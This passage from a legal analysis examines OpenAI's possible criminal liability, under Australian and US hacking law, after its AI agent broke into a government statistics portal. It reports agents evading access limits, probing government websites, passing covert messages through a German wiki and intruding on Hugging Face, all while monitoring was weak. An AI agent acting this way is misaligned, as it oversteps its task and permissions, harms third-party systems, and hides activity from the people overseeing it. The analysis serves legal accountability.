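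The file adds little to a charge under section 478.1, because reading the internal files is enough for that offence. To rely on the file, the prosecutor would have to show that the data the agent modified was restricted, which might depend on where on the server the file went. The file matters mainly under section 477.2, which applies to any data and so avoids the dispute about access controls.

Section 477.2 poses a separate difficulty because the person must be reckless about whether the modification impairs access to data, or the reliability, security or operation of data. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor must show that someone was aware of a substantial risk of impairment and took it without justification. The file's harmlessness alone would not give OpenAI a defence, because the section allows a conviction even if there "is or will be no actual impairment".

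The risk must also come from the modification itself. Outsiders could already write to the portal's server before the agent arrived, and the file did not make that weakness worse, so the agent did not impair the portal's security by revealing it. The repairs and hardening in September were likewise a response to the weakness. The case would look different if the agent had overwritten a settings file that the reports depended on, or left behind a program that let others in. The parliamentary committee's example of the offence is infecting a computer with malware, which is very different from adding a small test file.

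The law firm Sparke Helmore discussed both offences after AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations in July. It summarised section 477.2 as causing unauthorised modification of data, without mentioning impairment. On that summary, the test file would expose OpenAI to an offence with a maximum penalty of ten years' imprisonment, but the full section requires considerably more.

Forensic evidence could still change the assessment. Albanese spoke of "files" in the plural, and the risk depends partly on what the agent wrote, where it wrote it, how many files there were and whether any stayed on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model deleted data. Read literally, that suggests the test file was still there when the run ended, although OpenAI's security team probably meant the portal's own data.

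### Whether starting the agent caused the access

As far as anyone has disclosed, someone started the agent, and the agent then produced the instructions that reached the portal's server. Nobody at OpenAI typed them. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access or modification if the person's conduct "substantially contributes to it". Under section 476.1, a function of a computer must also have caused the access "directly or indirectly". Both provisions fit a chain in which an employee starts a program, the program sends a request and a distant server responds.

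OpenAI's staff wrote the task, supplied the tools and set the agent running, apparently with a live internet connection. Without these steps, none of the requests would have reached the portal. The general part of the Code (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) attributes a physical element of an offence to a company if an employee commits it within the actual or apparent scope of employment. Running an evaluation was presumably part of these employees' jobs.

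OpenAI could argue that its contribution was not substantial, because it asked for publicly available figures and the agent came up with the break-in. In ordinary criminal law, another person's free and informed decision can break the chain of causation between a defendant's act and its result. But the agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be prosecuted, and its output is hard to treat as another person's decision.

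The defendant's act also does not have to be the last step before the harm. In *Royall v The Queen* (1991), a woman fell to her death from a bathroom window after a violent attack. The High Court upheld her attacker's murder conviction even though she might have jumped to escape. It is hard to see why the next step of a running program should break the chain of causation when a frightened person's jump need not.

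Section 10.1 of the Code provides a defence for events outside a person's control, and it expressly covers a "non-human act or event", but OpenAI could not use it against a charge under section 478.1 or 477.2. The defence applies only to offences with an element of strict or absolute liability, meaning one for which the prosecutor need not prove fault, and neither offence has such an element.

The word "substantially" still excludes some contributors. A company that rented computers to OpenAI contributed to the breach only in the way the electricity supplier did. The engineers who trained the model months earlier are harder to classify, because they shaped how it responded to obstacles but may have had nothing to do with this run. Services Australia also contributed by running a vulnerable server, but a result can have several substantial causes, and a victim's poor security is not a defence.

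A court would probably find causation proved. The test is so broad that it arguably covers even an innocent consumer whose chatbot breaks into the portal, because the break-in would not have happened without the consumer's question. The consumer's only protection is that the offences also require intention and knowledge, and OpenAI will rely on those requirements too.

### Conduct in the United States, results in Australia

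Australian criminal law does not usually apply to what foreigners do in their own countries. Section 476.3 of the Code extends the reach of the computer offences by applying section 15.1 ("extended geographical jurisdiction—category A"). The offences can therefore apply to a foreign company such as OpenAI if the conduct, or a result of it, occurred at least partly in Australia. Section 15.1 also covers Australian citizens and companies wherever they act, as the Attorney-General's Department's *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A* explains, but this would matter only if one of them were a defendant.

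OpenAI has not said where the computers running the agent were, but suppose they were in the United States and the portal's server was in Australia. Under section 16.2, a person who sends an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia, or causes one to be sent, acts partly in Australia. Each request from the agent to the portal would be such a communication. The words "causes to be sent" cover an employee who started the agent but never saw the requests.

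If that argument somehow failed, the prosecution could rely on the results of the conduct. The Code counts a result for this purpose only if it is a physical element of the offence. Access to the portal's files and the appearance of a new file both qualify, and both happened on the server. The prosecution would have more difficulty if the server was in another country, but nobody has suggested that it was.

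Section 15.1 also has a defence for foreigners who act wholly abroad, in a place with no corresponding offence. It would not help OpenAI, because the company's conduct was partly in Australia under section 16.2 and, in any case, the United States has its own hacking law, the CFAA.

The same rule about electronic communications probably removes the need for the Attorney-General's consent. Section 16.1 requires a prosecutor to get that consent in writing before starting proceedings against a foreign person or company for conduct "wholly in a foreign country". If the agent's requests put OpenAI's conduct partly in Australia, consent is not required. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the relevant conduct was starting the run, which happened entirely in California, and that the requests were only a consequence. The words "causes to be sent" make that argument weak. A cautious prosecutor would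 ask for consent anyway, because getting it takes little effort and a dispute over whether the case had validly begun could take months. Section 16.1 allows police to arrest and charge a person before consent is given.

The Code's reach determines only whether an Australian court could try the case. Sparke Helmore expects evidence to be harder to collect because the case crosses borders. The most important computers, logs and witnesses are probably in the United States.

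### The maximum fines

A court cannot imprison a company, so section 4B of the Crimes Act 1914 (Cth) converts the maximum prison term into a maximum fine. The court multiplies the term in months by five to get a number of penalty units, the standard measure of federal fines. It can fine a company up to five times that number. A penalty unit was worth A$330 on 19 June. It was due to rise with inflation on 1 July, but the increase does not apply to earlier conduct.

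| Offence | Maximum term | Units for an individual | Units for a company | Maximum company fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 478.1 | 24 months | 120 | 600 | A$198,000 |
| Section 477.2 | 120 months | 600 | 3,000 | A$990,000 |

These are the maximum penalties for each offence, and courts reserve them for the worst cases. A company with no earlier convictions that reported its own breach, even if late, would expect to pay much less.

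OpenAI's agents entered four Australian systems without authorisation, including the portal. If a prosecutor could prove every element of section 478.1 for each system, the combined maximum would be A$792,000. The failed approach to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare could in theory support a fifth charge, for attempt, which carries the same maximum as the offence itself. But this charge would be the hardest of the five to prove, because an attempt requires intention or knowledge for every physical element.

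None of these fines would hurt OpenAI, which Toby Walsh described as a trillion-dollar company. The Code sets much larger company fines for some other offences. Intentional false dealing with accounting documents, under section 490.1, carries up to ten years in prison for an individual, the same as section 477.2, but the maximum fine for a company is at least 100,000 penalty units (A$33 million at June's rate) and can be higher depending on the company's benefit or turnover. Parliament has never added a similar scale for companies to the computer offences. The conviction itself would therefore matter more to OpenAI than the fine, because it could affect the company's reputation and its chances of winning government contracts.

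### The Sydney prosecution over ChatGPT-written code

A case already before the New South Wales courts raises some of the same issues. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that a 40-year-old man pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. Police allege that in early 2025 someone took almost 9,000 sensitive documents, including apprehended violence orders, from the state's online court registry. Prosecutors say the accused used ChatGPT to write Python scripts that downloaded the documents in bulk. After hearings in September, the Downing Centre Local Court adjourned the case for two weeks, and no verdict appears to have been publicly reported since.

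The report does not name the statute, but it is most likely section 308H of the Crimes Act 1900 (NSW), because a police prosecutor is running the case and the charge matches the state offence. Mondaq's *Unauthorised computer function offences in Australia* describes that offence in nearly the same terms as section 478.1. The accused must intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and an access control system must restrict the data. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

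The police prosecutor told the court that the case "in a nutshell" was about a user who obtained data by computer coding without authorisation. That summary, which would put OpenAI in serious trouble over the portal, omits the accused's state of mind, on which the defence has concentrated. The accused's barrister indicated that there might be no dispute that his client was responsible for some of the conduct, but argued that the prosecution had to prove his client knew the access was unauthorised, and that recklessness would not be enough. Section 478.1 also uses the word "knows", so OpenAI could make the same argument.

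In other respects the Sydney prosecution is easier than a case over the portal would be. The court registry had logins, and prosecutors allege that the accused turned to ChatGPT for legal advice when his login was blocked, so it should be easier to prove that the data was restricted. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the code, but a person decided what it was for and ran it, so in legal terms the script was a tool. OpenAI's agent chose its own target and method, so there may have been no human decision to enter the portal.

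The Sydney prosecutors also want to use the accused's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. According to his barrister, he asked the chatbot whether "what was done was unauthorised" or a crime. The question could help the prosecution by showing that he suspected he had done wrong, or the defence by showing that he did not know. Which side it helps depends largely on whether he asked before or after the downloads. The closest equivalents at OpenAI would be the prompt, the agent's logs and any messages between staff before and during the run.

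Local Court decisions set no precedent, so a verdict would not bind a court hearing a case against OpenAI. A conviction would confirm that a person who uses AI-written code can commit the offence, but few lawyers doubt that. It would not settle how to prove knowledge against a company whose staff may never have seen what their software was doing.

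## Proving that the company had the required state of mind

State of mind is the weakest part of a prosecution over the portal. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, the computer offence that fits the facts better, requires that the defendant intended to cause access to restricted data and knew the access was unauthorised. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the entry on 18 June (19 June in Australia), or knew about it before August. A prosecutor would have to find a person whose knowledge is not yet public, or persuade a court that a company can know something none of its people knew.

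### Why recklessness is not enough

Division 5 of the Code defines the four standard fault elements, which courts rank from most to least serious. The tests in this table follow the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Commonwealth offences*, a guide for trial judges. The examples are hypothetical.

| Fault element | Test | An OpenAI employee who would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Means to bring a result about, or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events | Tells the agent to get into the portal's internal files |
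| Knowledge | Is aware that a circumstance or result exists, or will exist in the ordinary course of events | Sees that the agent is inside the internal files and keeps it running |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification | Has seen similar agents break into websites and starts the run anyway |
| Negligence | Falls so far short of reasonable care, when the risk is so high, that the conduct merits criminal punishment | Never thinks about the risk, although any competent researcher would have |

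Proof of intention or knowledge also proves recklessness, but not the reverse. Parliament wrote "intends" and "knows" into section 478.1, so the employee in the third row is not guilty under it even if the agent does exactly what she feared. Section 477.2 does not cover her either, because it also requires knowledge of the lack of authority. If section 478.1 had not specified a fault element, the Code's default rule would have made recklessness about the access enough to convict her.

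An honest mistake of fact also protects a defendant. Someone who sincerely believed that the agent could reach only public pages would lack the required knowledge, even if the belief was careless. However, a jury might doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

Prosecutors seldom have a confession, so they usually prove knowledge by inference. In *Pereira v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1988), the High Court held that a jury can infer knowledge from suspicious circumstances and a failure to ask questions, but only if no other rational conclusion is open. In *Smith v The Queen* (2017), a drug importation case, it confirmed that a jury can infer intention when a person was aware of a real chance that he was carrying drugs and went ahead. A manager who suspected that agents were breaking into websites and told staff not to look at the logs would be at risk under both decisions,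 but an employee who never read the logs would not.

Recklessness is harder to distinguish from knowledge when software runs many times. Suppose a manager knew that one run in 50,000 ended in a break-in and approved a million runs. The risk in any single run would be tiny, but she could expect about 20 break-ins, and a prosecutor could fairly say she was aware that they would occur "in the ordinary course of events". OpenAI might reply that "the access" in section 478.1 means the access named in the charge, and that she had never heard of the portal. That reply is not very convincing, because someone who releases a computer virus does not know which computers it will enter either. The main difficulty for a prosecutor would be proving that one person knew both the rate and the number of runs before 18 June, and nobody has published evidence of that.

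### Whose acts and states of mind count as OpenAI's

Part 2.5 of the Code adapts these rules to companies, beginning with conduct. Section 12.2 makes OpenAI responsible for the conduct of the employee who started the run, and it also covers a company's officers and "agents". The AI agent probably does not count as an agent in this sense, because a legal agent has to be a person.

A prosecutor who could not find out who started the run could still argue that the company itself committed the physical element of the offence. Section 12.2 is not the only way to attribute a physical element to a company, according to *12.2 Physical elements*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code for practitioners. For example, a company can cause pollution by letting waste escape from its plant, even if nobody identifies the worker responsible. An AI agent escaping from a research environment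 and entering someone else's server is a reasonable analogy. But this establishes only what the company did, not its state of mind, and many pollution offences do not require knowledge.

For fault, section 12.3 tells the court to attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". The Attorney-General’s Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* reproduces the four ways of proving this:

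- The board of directors intentionally, knowingly or recklessly carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A high managerial agent did so. This means an employee, legal agent or officer senior enough for their conduct to represent the company's policy.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the provision.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with the provision.

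Prosecutors seem unable to prove the company's state of mind through its board, since no published evidence suggests that OpenAI's directors knew about the run. Even if the directors approved research on AI agents in general, that is not the same as authorising an offence.

The high managerial agent route depends on the seniority of the person at fault. It restates the rule in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), in which the British supermarket chain avoided conviction over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to count as the company. An engineer who runs evaluations is probably also too junior, though the head of a research division might not be. A company can also avoid liability by this route if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. OpenAI might struggle to prove this because it ran an unreleased model without the usual safeguards.

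When an offence requires more than recklessness, as section 478.1 does, section 12.3(5) prevents a prosecutor from proving the company's knowledge by showing that a senior manager recklessly approved the research. Without this rule, a prosecutor might try to do so because the board and managerial routes both mention recklessness.

The two culture routes are broader, because a court can use them to attribute the fault of any employee, however junior, to the company. "Culture" includes an attitude or practice that exists only in the part of the company where the events happened, so a prosecutor could concentrate on one research team. A court would consider whether a senior manager had authorised similar offences before, and whether the employee who committed this one had reason to expect approval.

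But the culture has to concern the "relevant provision", which here is the ban on unauthorised access. Careless monitoring would not in itself show that the company tolerated hacking. Messages in which researchers celebrated a run that got past a login page, or proof that they kept rewarding answers they knew had come from closed systems, would be much better evidence.

Negligence would be easier to prove than the state of mind that the two computer offences require, but it is not enough for either of them. Under section 12.4, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees and find the company negligent even if no individual was. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* lists inadequate supervision and failure to get information to the people who need it as evidence of negligence. Separate decisions about the prompt, the network connection and the safeguards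 might together amount to criminal negligence. Section 12.3 contains no such rule for knowledge, so a court probably could not combine what different employees knew to find that the company had the required knowledge.

### Whether a company can be guilty when no human is

If OpenAI's research team had a poor culture but nobody intended the entry or knew about it, the prosecution would have to use the culture routes to prove the company's state of mind even though no individual was guilty.

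The Attorney-General's Department thinks some human must have had the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires before it can be attributed to the company. Section 12.3 refers to authorising or permitting "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody must have committed one. The Department's guide gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaches the rules and kills a worker. The company can be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. If its bad culture were also enough to attribute an intention to kill, it would be guilty of murder on the same facts. Only the driver's state of mind can separate the two crimes. The Department also reads "permitted" as giving permission, which is more than failing to prevent something.

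The guide acknowledges a contrary view. Eric Colvin, a law professor, argued in 1995 that fault can lie in a company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". The wording of the Code gives this some support. Section 12.3(5) limits the board and managerial routes but does not mention culture. Parliament also let prosecutors rely on a company's failure to create the right culture, and those words do not naturally describe a company that has authorised a known crime. The Attorney-General's Department itself accepts, when discussing section 12.2, that a company can be guilty when its employee is not, because "offence" in that section means the one charged against the company. A prosecutor could ask a court to read section 12.3 in the same way.

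The guide does not bind judges, who have rarely had to interpret the culture provisions. Christian Porter, then Attorney-General, mentioned the regime's complexity and "its challenges as a mechanism for attributing corporate criminal liability" when he asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review it. The question is open, but the Department's reading is more likely to succeed. A court would expect clearer words from Parliament before taking the large step of convicting a company on the basis of knowledge that nobody in it had.

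On that reading, Blaine Hattie was right to tell Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Hattie gave the restricted data offence as a relevant example but did not say whether anyone had committed it. In most corporate crime, such as bribery by a sales manager, a human has the guilty mind and the dispute is whether it counts as the company's. When an AI agent enters a server, there may be no one with a guilty mind. Even if the agent's logs describe a page as off limits, the software generated that text, so it is evidence of knowledge only if a person read it in time.

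### Reading a company's intention from its systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, thinks looking for a guilty individual is often the wrong place to start. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", companies reveal and form their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they use. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, gives the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that she means to bake a cake, whether she beats the eggs by hand or with a food processor. If she claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, an observer can conclude that she means to make pancakes.

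Bant reasons that a company must know the critical features of any system it successfully runs, because otherwise the system would work only by luck. She argues that a company that blames a mistake should have to prove the mistake. She applies the same reasoning to automated systems, whose default settings and parameters show what the company chose. In her view, a court therefore need not look for one employee who had both the power to act and the guilty mind.

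The High Court of Australia supported the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case brought by Australia's consumer regulator. According to the court's summary, a college offered vocational courses that the federal government funded through student loans. It removed enrolment safeguards against a known risk that people would enrol unwittingly or in unsuitable courses. Briggs's *High Court clarifies principles governing unconscionable conduct and accessorial liability* (2024) reports that the court unanimously dismissed the appeals of the college and a senior executive. The college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, and the executive had been knowingly concerned in it.

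Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Justice James Edelman took a similar position, which he called systems liability. He wrote that a company can act or form an intention through automated processes if someone built the system with the authority of senior people. Bant worries that requiring senior authority would let a company escape liability by keeping its senior officers ignorant. A prosecutor should be able to meet that requirement here, because senior people at OpenAI presumably authorised its evaluation system.

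The decision's reach is less certain. Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, told general readers that the High Court had found that companies think and act through their systems. This somewhat overstates the decision, because only two of the seven judges developed the theory, although Bant's later article argues that two others endorsed Gordon's analysis. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, a message to other legal scholars, Bant (2024) said more cautiously that the reasoning is arguably general enough to apply in both civil and criminal law.

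A criminal court would have less freedom to adopt Bant's theory than the High Court had in a consumer case. Chapter 2 of the Criminal Code sets out all the general principles of criminal responsibility for federal offences, and the Judicial Commission of NSW advises judges to turn to the common law mainly when the Code is ambiguous or uses a technical term. A judge could use the theory to interpret the culture routes in Part 2.5, which are ambiguous, but could not replace Part 2.5 with it. Nor could a judge adopt the part of the theory that requires a company to prove its own mistake, because the prosecution has to prove every fault element beyond reasonable doubt.

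The theory would also give an uncertain result for OpenAI. Like the college, OpenAI ran a system without safeguards that it normally used. But the college could claim government money for the enrolments that followed, while nobody has suggested that OpenAI had any use for the portal's program files. OpenAI's system was evidently meant to test whether a model could find a published figure.

The cooking example fits poorly too, because an AI agent chooses steps that nobody wrote into a recipe. OpenAI knew that it had built a persistent agent and connected it to the internet, but this does not mean it knew the agent would take over a function of somebody's server. Bant's argument would be much stronger if OpenAI had learned that its agents were repeatedly breaking into websites and had changed nothing.

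### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal addressed whose knowledge counts when software acts and no human is watching. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left it with almost no orders. B2C2's trading program then sold ether to other customers for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set that price for occasions when there were too few orders to calculate a realistic one. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it.

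The majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They accepted that he had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

The decision concerned contracts and does not bind an Australian court, but a prosecutor could cite it to argue that the person whose knowledge matters need not be the one who set the program running. The court could then consider what the people who trained OpenAI's model had learned about it by the time the agent entered the portal. If they knew that it regularly got past access controls, their testimony would help the prosecution more than that of the researcher who asked about medical spending.

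Even so, *Quoine* probably helps OpenAI more. The majority still required a human, not the program, to have the knowledge. They also relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An AI agent is much less predictable, so those who trained it know less about what it will do in a particular run. Mance's approach would suit the prosecution, since anyone watching the agent might have seen at once that it was breaking in. But that approach depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, which is a test for negligence, while section 478.1 requires proof of what somebody actually knew.

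### What OpenAI knew by 18 June

Fault must exist at the time of the conduct, so the cut-off is late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. Other OpenAI agents had been working on outside websites before then. It is harder to establish when staff found out about the incidents than when the incidents happened.

| Activity | When it happened | When OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used a web scanning service to avoid access limits | From 6 March | No published date |
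| Attempt on an Australian government public health website | May | No published date; confirmed by September |
| Edits to a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | By about 22 June, on the researchers' inference |
| Entry into the portal | 18 June | August |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Investigators examined 26 June to 13 July | 19 to 20 July |

The German wiki incident is the most likely to reveal earlier knowledge by OpenAI. Agents used DseWiki, a dormant site for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began leaving lists of links on 24 May and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped on 22 June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended after OpenAI-linked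 visits to the site, which the researchers who found the edits took as a sign that OpenAI staff had discovered it.

If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by 22 June, four days after the portal entry. The exact dates of the visits matter because a visit on 17 June would mean that someone had found agents writing to an outside website the day before another agent wrote to the portal. The wiki's access logs, if they survive, could establish the dates without OpenAI's cooperation.

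Even if an employee had known about the wiki earlier, that would not prove the offence. Anyone could edit the site, so agents could fill it with messages without reaching restricted data. An employee who saw the messages would have learned that agents had a live internet connection and were doing things outside their tasks. That supports an argument that she was reckless about what another agent might do, but it falls well short of showing that she knew one would enter the internal files of a government server.

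Outside researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki activity only in late August, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. OpenAI denied claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Those claims could damage the company's reputation for candour, but nothing published connects them to the period before 18 June.

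The attempt on a government website in May resembles the portal breach more closely. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises findings by Transluce, an AI oversight research lab, and a *New York Times* report about them. Agents doing ordinary data collection probed an Australian public health website, an American university's digital library and Data USA, a public statistics site. OpenAI confirmed all three incidents. Transluce found few probes and no evidence that any succeeded.

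Transluce also traced agents' use of a web scanning service to get around access limits back to 6 March, when one agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. If someone at OpenAI had read those logs, a prosecutor could argue that this person knew what the agents did when a website refused them access. But the logs' existence does not prove that anyone had read them. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that agents had exchanged messages for months before July, but the existence of those messages does not prove that anyone had read them either. A May incident at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, should stay out of the case unless investigators can tie it to OpenAI and establish when staff learned of it.

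Warnings from OpenAI's staff are more promising for a prosecutor because they concern what people knew. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that employees complained of unsatisfactory monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company ignored them. The intrusion was in July, so the complaints probably came before 18 June, but a prosecutor would need to prove the exact dates.

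The content of the warnings matters as much as their timing. The public warnings are about weak supervision, such as nobody watching the tests. No public warning says that agents were breaking into websites, which would have been a report of a crime in progress or something close to it. The public warnings are good evidence of negligence and could support an argument about the company's culture, particularly if the people who ignored them were senior.

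The Hugging Face intrusion cannot show earlier knowledge, because it came after the portal entry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June, a week after that entry. The later timeline does suggest that OpenAI saw little of what its agents were doing. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents. OpenAI was investigating an incident of its own by 19 July, but realised only on 20 July that the two were the same. A company that took days to recognise its own agents in a publicised attack could plausibly have missed a quiet entry into a statistics portal in June. This supports an argument that OpenAI did not know about the entry, but it also makes its supervision look worse.

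OpenAI's knowledge would be easier to prove for conduct from August onward. Transluce observed agents using similar methods as late as 16 September, after OpenAI had learned about the Hugging Face and portal incidents. If any of that activity came from OpenAI and reached restricted data, the company would find it much harder to deny knowing what its agents might do. OpenAI has said it found no further incidents involving Australian websites, so an Australian prosecutor may not have a later entry to charge.

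### The strongest case for each side

On the published evidence, a prosecutor would do best to rely on OpenAI's failure to maintain a culture that required compliance with section 478.1. The company tested an unreleased model without its usual safeguards and apparently gave it a live internet connection. Its agents had already probed a government website, and its own employees had warned that monitoring was inadequate. The prosecutor would ask the court to accept Colvin's reading of the Code, and would cite Gordon and Edelman for the proposition that a company knows how its own systems work. The prosecutor would argue that, with so many runs, OpenAI must have been aware that some would end in unauthorised access.

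OpenAI would answer that all of this describes negligence. The task was to find public figures, and nobody has produced an instruction to break in or identified a person who knew that the agent had done so. The Department's guide supports the company's position that there must be a guilty human, and section 12.3(5) rules out a conviction based on managers' recklessness. Its lawyers could also quote a critic, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a report on the agents' activity. He told Axios in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that such behaviour was "very obviously against lab intentions".

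The defence currently has a considerably stronger case. The prosecution's argument depends on an untested reading of Part 2.5, and a court could accept that reading and still find that OpenAI's culture was careless about supervision but did not tolerate hacking. The evidence most likely to reverse this would be a message sent before the run ended on 18 June, in which someone at OpenAI described the agent entering the portal's internal files and someone with authority over the run let it continue. The prosecutor could then point to a person who knew, and argue about seniority and culture in the usual way.

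## Applying United States law

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the staff who ran the evaluation and the records they kept are probably in the United States too. An American court can order the company to produce documents and can enforce a judgment directly against its assets. Whatever Australia decides, American prosecutors could also charge OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

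On the published facts, such a prosecution would probably fail for the same reason as an Australian one, since nobody has identified a human who intended the agent to enter the portal's internal files. A civil claim under American law is more promising.

### The federal hacking offences

Four CFAA offences could apply to the portal entry. The table follows the U.S. Code's official text, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, and gives the maximum prison terms for a first offence.

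| Provision | What a prosecutor must prove | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | A person intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and so obtained information | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | A person knowingly caused the transmission of code or a command, and so intentionally caused damage | Ten years if it caused a listed harm, such as a loss of US$5,000; otherwise one |
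| (a)(5)(B) | A person intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and so recklessly caused damage | Five years if it caused a listed harm; otherwise one |
| (a)(5)(C) | A person intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and so caused damage and loss, even without recklessness | One year |

The offence in (a)(2)(C) fits best, because the agent obtained information when it read the program files and listed the others, and the prosecutor need not prove damage. The five-year maximum sentence applies if, for example, the offence was "for purposes of commercial advantage". A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI evaluates models to sell them. OpenAI would answer that the break-in had no commercial purpose, since the figures it wanted were free.

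General federal sentencing law caps a company's fine at US$200,000 for an offence with a one-year maximum sentence and US$500,000 for a more serious one, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher. Like the Australian fines, either fixed amount would be trivial for OpenAI.

The other three offences require damage, which the CFAA defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. The test file is an even weaker basis for a charge here than under section 477.2 of Australia's Criminal Code, which allows a conviction without any impairment. A prosecutor could argue that the server lost its integrity when it began following an outsider's commands, but the agent did not create the weakness that allowed this.

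The portal's location is unlikely to prevent a charge. A "protected computer" can be outside the United States if its use affects American interstate or foreign commerce or communication. OpenAI could object that a site for Australian health statistics has little to do with American commerce. But people in the United States can use the portal, and on 18 June its server answered requests that probably came from there.

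### What *Van Buren* decided about access

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department prohibited personal use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not commit this offence by obtaining it for another.

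A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021). The Supreme Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either has permission to enter a system, or part of one, or does not.

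The portal's public statistics were open to anyone, so OpenAI would not have violated the CFAA by collecting them with software or for a reason that Services Australia had not expected. Access to the program files and settings was probably unauthorized, because the public had no permission to see them.

OpenAI could reply that the server had no gate where the agent entered, because the agent needed no password. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not explain how a wrongdoer must get around a gate. The Court also left open whether contracts and written policies count as gates, or only technical barriers do. The dispute resembles the Australian one over restricted data, and evidence of how the portal protected its files would help settle both. The American prosecutor has slightly more room, because the CFAA does not mention an access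 control system.

Because anyone may use the portal, OpenAI could also argue that the agent had some authorisation but exceeded it. This argument might defeat a charge under (a)(5)(B) or (C), which mention only access "without authorization", but not one under (a)(2), which also covers exceeding authorised access.

Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to evade technical barriers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) covers a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to the article's headline, the ruling means that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, but its user might.

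Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI contacts the other company's server. That distinction could matter greatly to a company that sells browsing software, but it is less useful to OpenAI, which both supplied and used the agent.

### Whether anyone at OpenAI intended the access

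At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the 2026 intrusions as crimes. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Ohm suggested taking any of the lengthy reports on OpenAI's incidents and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession.

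Ohm was discussing the Hugging Face attack, but the same substitution also works on OpenAI's email about the portal. An employee who had found a way to run instructions on the server, read its program files and created a test file there would have little defence. However, the substitution adds a human who meant to do it, which a prosecutor lacks in the agent's case. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

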